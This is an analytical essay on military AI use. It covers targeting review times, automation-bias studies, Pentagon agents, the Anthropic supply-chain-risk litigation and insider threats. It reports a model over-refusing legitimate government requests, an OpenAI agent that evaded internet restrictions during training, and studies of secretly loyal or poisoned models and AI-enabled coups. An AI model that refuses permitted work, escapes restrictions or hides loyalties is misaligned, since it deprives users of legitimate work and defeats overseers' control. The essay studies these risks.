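The military usually says that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote on 11 March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". This is consistent with what is publicly known about Maven, but a person can make the final decision without having time to check anything.

Two figures in Probasco's report help to show how little time there might be. In exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people from the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, repeated the comparison in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Army leaders also hoped that firing units would one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. Together,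 the figures give

20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds of staff time per decision.

Both figures are genuine, but Probasco does not combine them. The figure of 20 people comes from exercises, while 1,000 decisions is a goal for firing units, which may involve many more people. A Defense News article did combine them. SDQuébec's notice of the article, *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets per hour* (2024), describes a team of 20 or fewer identifying and striking 1,000 targets an hour. That overstates the goal, because Probasco also counts dismissing a target as a decision. The corps also held a "1,000 Decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023, but the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes its purpose as making sure the corps's data were ready.

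The 72-second average hides large differences between decisions. If the staff dismiss 900 possible targets at ten seconds each, they use 9,000 of their 72,000 seconds and have ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. But if one commander has to approve all 100 in the same hour, she has only 36 seconds for each. Some targets need far longer. The Field Artillery Association's article presents the corps' ability to review a sensitive target within two hours as an achievement.

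The calculation also assumes that all 20 people spend the whole hour reviewing targets. It leaves out earlier work, such as weeks spent studying a site, and checks by people outside the cell, such as lawyers and firing crews. The first day in Iran was much slower than the goal, at about 42 targets struck per hour. That figure excludes targets that staff dismissed, and the number of staff involved is not public, so it does not show how long anyone spent on each decision.

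### Whether people follow the machine

An officer with enough time may still accept bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. In each round, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. The cadet then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

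When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The raw figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. The researchers attribute this to algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to trust a machine even when it is right. The result is doubtful because they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. They say they looked only at advice that contradicted the first answer, but the 516 rounds they counted for cadets nearly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The 44.4 per cent therefore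 probably includes many rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's correct advice.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Officers may therefore trust a new model about as much as the Pentagon vouches for it, which is sensible only if the model was tested well.

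Experienced personnel may trust a machine less than a colleague. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting tool to consider proposed strikes. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is one study with clear limitations. The disappearance of the gap also does not show that people became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

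A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, wondered whether the study's participants behaved differently because they knew they were being watched. The reader also quoted the study's passage on Lavender, Israeli software that suggested people to attack in Gaza. Operators reportedly approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted, which would mean commanders made much of the decision before any operator saw a name.

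Other experiments have had mixed results. The Modern War Institute describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews made more mistakes than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less before deciding. A targeting cell could lose its second opinions in the same way. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a civilian experiment in which showing people how confident the AI was helped them rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though some still followed wrong advice. By contrast, simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people may sometimes ignore an AI tool's data entirely.

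Ignoring a machine can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected the ship's correct identification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and shot it down. They also cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. As models improve, officers may check them less, and a rare error may be more likely to go unnoticed.

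The West Point experiment measured how people respond to wrong advice, but it could not measure whether they notice when a system omits something. It therefore provides little reassurance that they would notice if a summary left out the crucial report.

### More targets, even if every approval is right

A targeting system could change the course of a war even if officers checked every recommendation perfectly. The law of war permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but doesn't require them to attack every one. Shereshevsky points out that they often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the capacity to strike more. In his example, a human team finds 100 lawful targets in a year while an AI system finds 50 a day, which is more than 18,000 a year. A commander who struck even a tenth of those would cause far more destruction than before, without breaking the law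 or making a mistake about any target.

Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether two bitter enemies would cause much less destruction without such software. He suggests that the law could set stricter limits on civilian harm in AI-assisted strikes, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would address a problem that the approving officer cannot solve, since she considers one target at a time.

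### Code that outlasts the model

Code written by a model can affect people who never use the model. Suppose a model writes a function that sorts intelligence reports by date, and the function lists reports from one time zone a day late. An engineer who reads and tests the function before approving it would probably catch a crash, but she might miss this error if none of her test reports came from that time zone. The analyst who later reads the sorted list has no reason to suspect that a model was involved. Even if the Pentagon replaces the model, the error remains until someone finds it and rewrites the function.

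The public does not know how much military software contains such code. CSIS considers it possible that developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Maven itself, but neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed this. In March 2026 Michael praised Claude and OpenAI's Codex for coding, which suggests that the Pentagon was at least considering such use. Palantir also offers a tool called Maven Logic, which lets people build functions powered by a language model without writing code, so the last person to check a function may be someone who can't program. The Pentagon's September software instruction would help, because a team that has recorded which models it used can at least find the functions to re-examine.

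### Agents and the limits of GenAI.mil

An agent's output can take effect before anyone has read it. If the agent needs approval for each action, a supervisor can read a message before it is sent and block it. If the agent acts without approval, the last check is the person who gave it access. She can verify which systems it can reach, but she has to predict what it will do there, and she can find its mistakes in the log only afterwards.

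When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, it said Gemini would provide "intelligent agentic workflows". Federal Times' *Pentagon taps Google Gemini, launches new site to boost AI use* (2025) explains these as software that makes decisions and takes actions with minimal human involvement. Google later added Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents by describing them in ordinary language. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* gives modest examples, such as summarising action items and drafting award submissions.

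Edwards reported that Stanley had counted more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil on 30 June 2026, and a photograph published with Vincent's article shows a Pentagon task force training sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents on 23 July. So the official who complained to Vincent in September about agents, connections to other software and the email inbox can't have been right that nobody could build agents on GenAI.mil. The official may have lacked access to Agent Designer or wanted agents that act in other systems.

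The complaints about other software and the inbox fit the Pentagon's description of the site. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists chat, files, projects, custom versions of ChatGPT and reusable playbooks for Grok among the functions available when ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August. None of these implies a connection to another military system. An agent on the site in September could probably draft a request for fuel, but a person would have had to copy it into an email or a supply system. That person could stop a bad request, provided she read it first.

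These limits may be temporary, since the Pentagon has said it will add features. In November MeriTalk described an agent that had shortened a cyber workflow, but the task force that built it works on three platforms, so it may not have run on GenAI.mil. Maven already goes further in some respects. According to Palantir's documentation, Maven Agent Studio gives assistants an organisation's own information and tools. In an example the company published in March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. To judge how much influence any of these agents has, a reader would need a list of its permissions, showing which systems it can change and which actions require a person's approval.

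## Measure how far the military depends on the vendor

An officer who relies on a model's summaries also relies on the company that trained it, and the company can exploit that reliance without giving anyone an order. How much it can gain depends on how long the military would need to replace the model and how long the work could wait. A threat to stop supplying the model gives the company little leverage if a headquarters can switch to another in an afternoon, but officials will think hard before rejecting the company's terms if switching takes six months and the work can wait only a week.

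### Contract limits, trained refusals and withdrawal

A vendor can restrict what the military does with a model by writing limits into the contract, by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by withdrawing the service. These methods work very differently in a static deployment, which uses a fixed copy of the model like the one Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon.

A contract limit is a promise by the customer. The usage policy for the Pentagon's version of Claude barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the restriction was a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from someone else before it could complain or sue. Such a limit still has some force, because government lawyers read contracts and officers usually follow their advice.

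A refusal trained into a model's weights is part of every copy, so it works without anyone's cooperation, even on a network with no connection to the developer. Suppose an analyst needs a translation of an intercepted message that describes a killing, and the model refuses because it misclassifies the task as a request for help with violence. Anthropic's staff might agree that she should have the translation, but they cannot switch the refusal off. They can only train a new version, which the Pentagon then has to test and install. Until then, she has to reword the request or find another model.

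A developer's withdrawal of a model can take effect within minutes on a service it hosts, but it cannot stop a static copy that the developer has no way to reach. Anthropic had no way to reach its copy, though it could still withhold the next version and its engineers' help. The installed copy would keep working as well as before and would become a handicap only gradually, as other companies' models improved. Moving a model onto a closed network therefore weakens the threat of withdrawal but does not weaken the refusals trained into the model.

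### The any-lawful-use term

An any-lawful-use contract clause lets the military use a model for any purpose the law permits. Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to accept one in autumn 2025, and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the clause into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The clause removes contract limits, but it does not by itself change what a developer has trained into the weights.

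Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft wording from December to early March. Amodei wanted to keep limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, for different reasons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that today's models are too unreliable to select and engage targets without a person. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. His objection to mass surveillance was that the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Better models might therefore remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would add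 to his worry about surveillance.

The two men met on 24 February, with Hegseth present. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

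Amodei called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The second threat is better evidence of dependence, since officials have little reason to compel a company to supply something they can easily buy elsewhere. The talks also continued after the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed it, Michael sent Amodei a new draft and commented, "I think we are very close here".

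Michael has since described Anthropic's restrictions as much broader. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company did not allow battlefield management or weapons development. That doesn't match the court records. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic permitted, along with foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Michael may have been thinking of the company's ordinary commercial terms.

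### The charge of an "operational veto"

In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's terms restricted operations more than the law required, and that the company "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". A veto lets someone stop a particular operation. A general ban on autonomous weapons is not quite a veto, since both sides agree on it in advance and planners can work around it.

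Michael's best evidence for something closer to a veto is his claim that officials would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to a red line. An officer in combat would then have had to wait for a company's answer, and the Pentagon could reasonably object to that. But officials would have had to call only about uses the contract already prohibited.

Amodei had already said in his public statement of 26 February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. The Pentagon cited as a counterexample the Anthropic executive who had asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. RedState reports that Anthropic submitted media reports to the court that identified the operation as the capture of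 Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

Accounts of that question differ on whether the contract clearly allowed the use. Michael's memorandum described the use as "clearly permitted" under the contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon's main contractor, and treated the question as a sign of hostility. The appeals court in Washington described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The difference matters because a supplier with usage limits sometimes has to ask whether a use falls within them, while questioning a use that the contract plainly allowed would have been more provocative.

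Amodei's statement is accurate if asking a question does not count as objecting. But RedState reports that defence officials began to doubt whether Claude would work as expected in future operations. A remark to a third company was enough to make the Pentagon reconsider a tool it relied on, although Anthropic had not used any of its means of influence.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The company challenged one designation in California and the other in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while it considered the challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial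 harm" to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. The removal of Claude therefore continued throughout the lawsuit.

On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies a bad motive, as the surrounding words do. The majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

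On that reading, Anthropic deliberately changes how Claude functions by training it to refuse certain tasks. If the Pentagon needs one of those tasks and the law permits it, the refusal counts as denying or disrupting the product's use. Katsas did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but he held that the act applies to what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons, as the National Law Review explains.

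The court cited evidence that Claude had refused government users more than once. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) lists refused requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

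Those refusals show that training can block legitimate work, but they are weaker evidence about the two contract limits in dispute. None of the requests on PJ Media's list obviously involved an autonomous weapon or the surveillance of Americans, and the refusals look like ordinary overcaution. Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of this work. The refusals also do not show that the company had trained the two limits into Claude Gov. The majority did not need to prove that, because it was enough that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might do it, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

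Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model that refuses a request is still running, and an analyst can see the refusal and try something else. But in an automated system that nobody is watching, an unexpected refusal could do as much harm as a shutdown.

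Anthropic argued that Hegseth could have chosen a milder measure, such as ending its contracts. The judges replied that the reasons for ending the contracts would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. They also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and skip a slow, uncertain review of every system that used Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. A general phrase at the end of a list normally takes its meaning from the specific items before it. She reasoned that because "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" describe hostile conduct, "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversion or deception, whereas Anthropic had announced its restrictions openly. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

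The National Law Review similarly argues that an ordinary software company that can cut off customers for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. The same reasoning seems to apply to OpenAI, which says it can update the classifiers in its classified deployment. Before the ruling, the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the argument that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on access can be an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

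The majority's view is accurate as a description of influence, since a model's refusal blocks an officer's request whether the developer meant well or badly. But all the main developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the test gives the Pentagon a legal ground for excluding almost any of them. In practice, which company it excludes will depend on the terms each one accepts.

### Why the California case ended differently

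On 27 August, Lin cancelled the other designation, which was based on an older law about national security systems. The two laws are similar but differ in a few decisive words.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Final phrase in the list | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
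| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Finding on retaliation for speech | The government retaliated | The government did not retaliate |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation upheld |

Lin read the law in her case as directed at covert acts and hacking, so it did not cover a company that openly insisted on contract terms. The majority in Washington said she had reasonably found no bad motive, but that the law in its own case did not require one.

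The two courts considered much the same events but disagreed about whether officials had retaliated against Anthropic, and the wording doesn't explain why. Lin found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for its criticism. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and noted that the department had kept doing business with the company through years of public advocacy on AI safety.

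One valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and the Washington ruling did not revive either. A contractor can therefore use Claude for its other customers, but not in its Pentagon work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, and excused the Pentagon for skipping the notice that the law requires. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026),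 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018; three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. No decision on the petition had been reported by late November.

### How long it took to remove Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks within 180 days, which meant by 1 September. On 10 September, after 189 days, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved. The department had missed its deadline, though apparently not by much. At the average pace up to then, the whole job would take

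189 days ÷ 0.9 = 210 days,

which ends on 1 October. Michael's target of the end of September was therefore plausible, provided the last tenth was no harder than the rest. It may well have been harder, because organisations tend to move the easy cases first. Michael's percentage could refer to systems, users or the volume of work, and these could give quite different results.

The 90 per cent figure probably measures the share of the work that had a new model, and switching models is the quickest part of a migration. For Maven, officials had to approve another model for the network, and Palantir's engineers had to connect it. Michael said Palantir's share had moved "months ago". If he meant at least two months, that switch took no more than about 18 weeks.

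Conditions for a transition were favourable. The Pentagon had held agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI since the previous summer, so it did not need to find a supplier first. Vetting Anthropic for its top-secret facility clearance had taken 18 months. Anthropic also cooperated, with Amodei repeatedly offering to help and promising in a February statement to avoid disrupting military operations. Claude kept running in the meantime, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that it supported US operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. If a hosted service had disappeared overnight, an 18-week wait would have been much harder on the military.

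Rebuilding the work around a model takes longer, and the Pentagon has published no figures for it. Suppose a command has 200 saved prompts and small programs that use Claude, and an engineer needs two days to adjust and retest each one for ChatGPT. That is 400 days of work, or eight weeks for a team of ten. The analysts also have to learn the new model's weaknesses, and no official can say exactly when they have finished. An analyst who knew which warnings the old model tended to drop from a summary has to find out which ones the new model drops, possibly through a mistake.

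One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of agents and of connections to other software. This suggests that the surrounding software can matter more to a user than the choice of model, and replacing the model leaves most of that software unchanged. The difference does not show that Claude's replacements are worse models, because Claude had never been available on GenAI.mil.

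It is still unclear whether the Pentagon finished removing Claude. When CNBC asked on 20 November whether the department used Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". He also excluded the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow. His answer does not establish that the department had removed every copy, since it could still be using Claude for other work.

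Some of that work may involve Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around April, a month after the removal order. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. Lin thought this cooperation was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It also suggests that the government depended on Anthropic most for Mythos. Several other companies sold models that could replace Claude for summaries and planning, but officials apparently did not want to give up Mythos.

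The exclusion also applies to contractors, whose contracts can forbid them to use Anthropic's products "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review asks whether this covers an accounting or personnel tool that uses Claude and only indirectly supports the work. Contractors have been asked to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, and some may stop using them entirely to be safe. Code that Claude wrote may also stay in military software after the model is removed. The removal will probably have no single completion date.

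### What several suppliers fix

Using several suppliers, as Michael now advocates, lets the military move work to another developer if one withdraws or falls behind, and gives each company less power to insist on its own terms. Hegseth used this advantage in February, when he told Anthropic that other vendors would not ask for a veto. But the same competition means that a developer that insists on a safeguard, even a sensible one, can lose the business to a less demanding rival.

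A second supplier helps in an emergency only if its model is already approved for the same network, connected to the same data and tested on the same tasks. Otherwise, switching still takes several months. Removing Gemini from GenAI.mil could be harder than removing Claude from Maven, because staff had more than eight months to build custom agents on GenAI.mil before any other frontier model arrived. The Pentagon would have to retest or replace the agents still in use.

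Different models may also depend on the same company or system. Let *h* be the chance that a shared part fails in a given year, *d* the chance that any one developer's service becomes unavailable, and *n* the number of developers. If the developers fail independently, the chance of losing every model is

*h* + (1 − *h*)*d*ⁿ.

Suppose *h* is 2 per cent and *d* is 5 per cent, figures chosen only for illustration. With one developer, the chance of losing everything is about 6.9 per cent. A second developer reduces it to 2.2 per cent, but having four only reduces it to 2.0 per cent. After the second developer, money is better spent on the shared part than on adding more developers.

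In Maven, that part is Palantir, the integrator. Palantir still supplied the data connections and screens when the Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok there. Cloud hosts can be another common point of failure, since several developers' models may run on one company's servers.

Models from different companies can also share a fault because their developers collect much of the same public text from the internet. Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a hidden behaviour in their test models. If such documents were on public websites, several developers might collect them without knowing. An officer who asked a second model to check the first would then get the same wrong answer twice and feel reassured. Nobody has shown that this has happened to a military model, but adding suppliers would not prevent it.

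### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A developer may also interrupt its service for reasons unrelated to the military. In September 2026, after an OpenAI agent evaded internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause training, evaluation and all tool use by its most capable models. Taken literally, that statement means the pause could stop a customer's agents, though ordinary chat would continue.

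The pause probably did not affect GenAI.mil. The site had opened ChatGPT to users three weeks earlier with a version older than OpenAI's latest, and OpenAI limited the pause to its most capable models. The effect on classified networks is harder to judge because the public record of OpenAI's agreement does not identify the versions in use there. OpenAI runs those models in the cloud and keeps some control over them. An investigator would need the version numbers and the service logs covering the pause, including records of any agents that stopped.

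### Allied forces

An allied force that uses an American model depends on the US government as well as on the vendor. NATO, for example, bought a version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for the command that runs its operations. If Washington ordered Palantir to stop serving the alliance, the company might have to comply even if it wanted to continue.

Ukraine had a similar problem with satellite images that month. It received them from Maxar, a US company, through a US government programme. Washington suspended Ukraine's accounts while pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia, although Maxar itself had no dispute with Ukraine. The suspension was short, ending after talks on 11 March, but a targeting cell may need new images every day.

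US export law can also apply to weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but it abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Under a rule of that kind, a static copy on an ally's own servers would keep working, but the next version might need a US licence. A hosted service could stop the day the US government ordered it to. Buying from OpenAI, Google and xAI together would not protect the ally, because the same government could stop all three.

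## Identify who could exploit the access

If a vendor withdraws its model, the military notices the same day, but anyone who wanted to turn the model against its users would need the military to keep using and trusting it. An insider at a vendor already has access, an outside intruder has to gain it, and a misaligned model has whatever access people give it during ordinary work.

### People inside a vendor

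An insider's options depend on where they work. Someone at the integrator or the cloud host could change the software around a model, but a colleague could find the change by reading the settings. Someone at the developer could plant new behaviour in the weights of the next version, where nobody can reliably read it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the best-known argument that someone with this access could threaten a government. A coup normally needs many participants, including soldiers who follow the plotters and civil servants who keep working for them, and any of these people can refuse or raise the alarm. If AI systems did most of this work, a very small group could carry out a coup without anyone else's consent.

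Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey him alone. A few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. Or the head of an AI company could build models with a secret loyalty, meaning they advance the interests of one person or organisation (the principal) and hide this from everyone else.

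Secret loyalty is the most relevant of these to commercial models, because the military would install the secretly loyal model itself. In one of the report's examples, autonomous military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Only some of the robots would have to be secretly loyal, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other forces did not intervene. Once models do most of the work of training their successors, a secretly loyal model could also pass on its loyalty without further help from the insider.

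Nobody has publicly identified a secret loyalty in a model that a military uses. The closest commercial example appears in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, which mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4. In July 2025, the month the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI, users noticed the model searching for Elon Musk's opinions, but only because they could see its searches. xAI said that when users asked for the model's own view, it had looked up what the company or Musk might have said. If that is right, a model can come to favour its owner without anyone planning it.

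### The safeguards proposed for military AI

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for both developers and governments. The ones that matter most for armed forces are:

- governments should buy military AI from several independent providers;
- no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup;
- developers should have rules against helping with coups, include them in their government contracts, and let independent teams test whether the models follow them;
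- auditors should look for secret loyalties in the model, its training data and the code used to train it;
- a developer's security should be strong enough to stop its own senior executives.

The Pentagon has partly diversified its suppliers, with eight companies on its classified networks since May 2026. But when several developers' models reach officers through Palantir's software, an insider at Palantir could affect all of those models. Executives are also harder to guard against than junior staff, because they can usually overrule the people who run security.

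To work on a closed network, a rule against helping with coups has to be a refusal trained into the model's weights, and the D.C. Circuit accepted trained refusals in September as a reason to exclude Anthropic. The rule would not in principle block any lawful use, because overthrowing the government is unlawful, but an overcautious model might also refuse to analyse a coup in another country. The Pentagon would then have to tolerate some wrongful refusals in return for protection against a rare danger, and its recent contract terms suggest it would be reluctant to do so.

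### How serious the danger is now

The coup argument requires a model that can understand its situation, judge when to act and scheme for its principal over a long period. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for a Washington think tank, write that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, but may gain these abilities in the near future. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, early experiments have produced loyalties that appear under limited conditions, but it is an open question whether current methods could produce a model that decides for itself when and how to help its principal.

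The insider also has to make the loyalty last. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) gives the example of someone inserting a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The remaining three months of legitimate training might erase it, so the insider must also train the model to resist correction. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI researchers can do this work for them. He still thinks the risk will become serious within a few years, and he worries most about company leaders and about governments that place agents inside the companies.

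Banerjee also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment. The list of plausible principals is short enough for auditors to test a model for loyalty to each one. It has about 25 high-priority people, or up to 2,000 if it includes every insider with access to training systems. Nobody can list all the unintended aims a model might have. Catching the person responsible for a secret loyalty also helps prevent a repeat, while misalignment may come back in the next training run.

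*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) gives this idea some support. The researchers trained small open models to favour one politician under particular conditions. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never found the loyalty with a standard set of prompts. When they did know it, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 7 to 17 per cent of answers, so asking many times about each name on a list might work. The rate fell to 3 per cent or less when the researchers diluted the loyal examples with a larger share of ordinary training data. Checking the training data still found loyal examples, but a military customer seldom sees a developer's training data.

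Banerjee also makes a weaker suggestion, which is to monitor what people ask automated researchers to do. An attacker has to explain the plan to the model in fairly plain language, so monitoring could catch an engineer. But Banerjee says that senior executives can bypass it, and they are among the insiders who worry him most.

A misaligned model could also exploit an attempted coup. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI systems they used to seize power, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. A model that only appeared loyal might then take power for itself. Safeguards against insiders are therefore more valuable, because some would also guard against misalignment.

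### An outside intruder

An intruder might steal a model's weights or alter them, but only alteration changes how the military's copy behaves. An adversary could still gain an advantage from a stolen copy by using it for its own forces or studying it to learn what kinds of reports the model tends to misread.

To change the customer's model, an intruder would have to get inside the closed network or corrupt the next version before it arrives, as the SolarWinds hackers did with ordinary software. Signatures and checksums protect the new version during delivery, while the customer's tests are the main protection against damage done during training. Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering gets too little attention compared with theft. They know of no framework for preventing secret changes equivalent to the one that RAND, a research organisation, has published for protecting weights from thieves.

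Public training data may be the easiest target, since attackers can alter it without breaking in. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the text in training its R1 model, and people could then get around some of the model's safeguards. One person did this alone, which is a reason to expect that a government could do more. However, creating a way around a chatbot's safeguards is much simpler than planting a bias that goes unnoticed in military use. There is also no public record of an intruder altering a frontier model that an armed force uses.

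Developers do not claim that they could keep out a determined state. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky said in 2026 that stopping states from stealing model weights would take "extreme" measures, which, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*, he thought "seem incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". The same article, from August, describes a flaw that could let outsiders recover the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers reported the flaw in May, and Transformer says the companies did nothing about it. The flaw exposed text that the models had written, not the weights, so it is only indirect evidence of how secure the weights are. But companies that leave a known flaw open for months may be slow to fix others.

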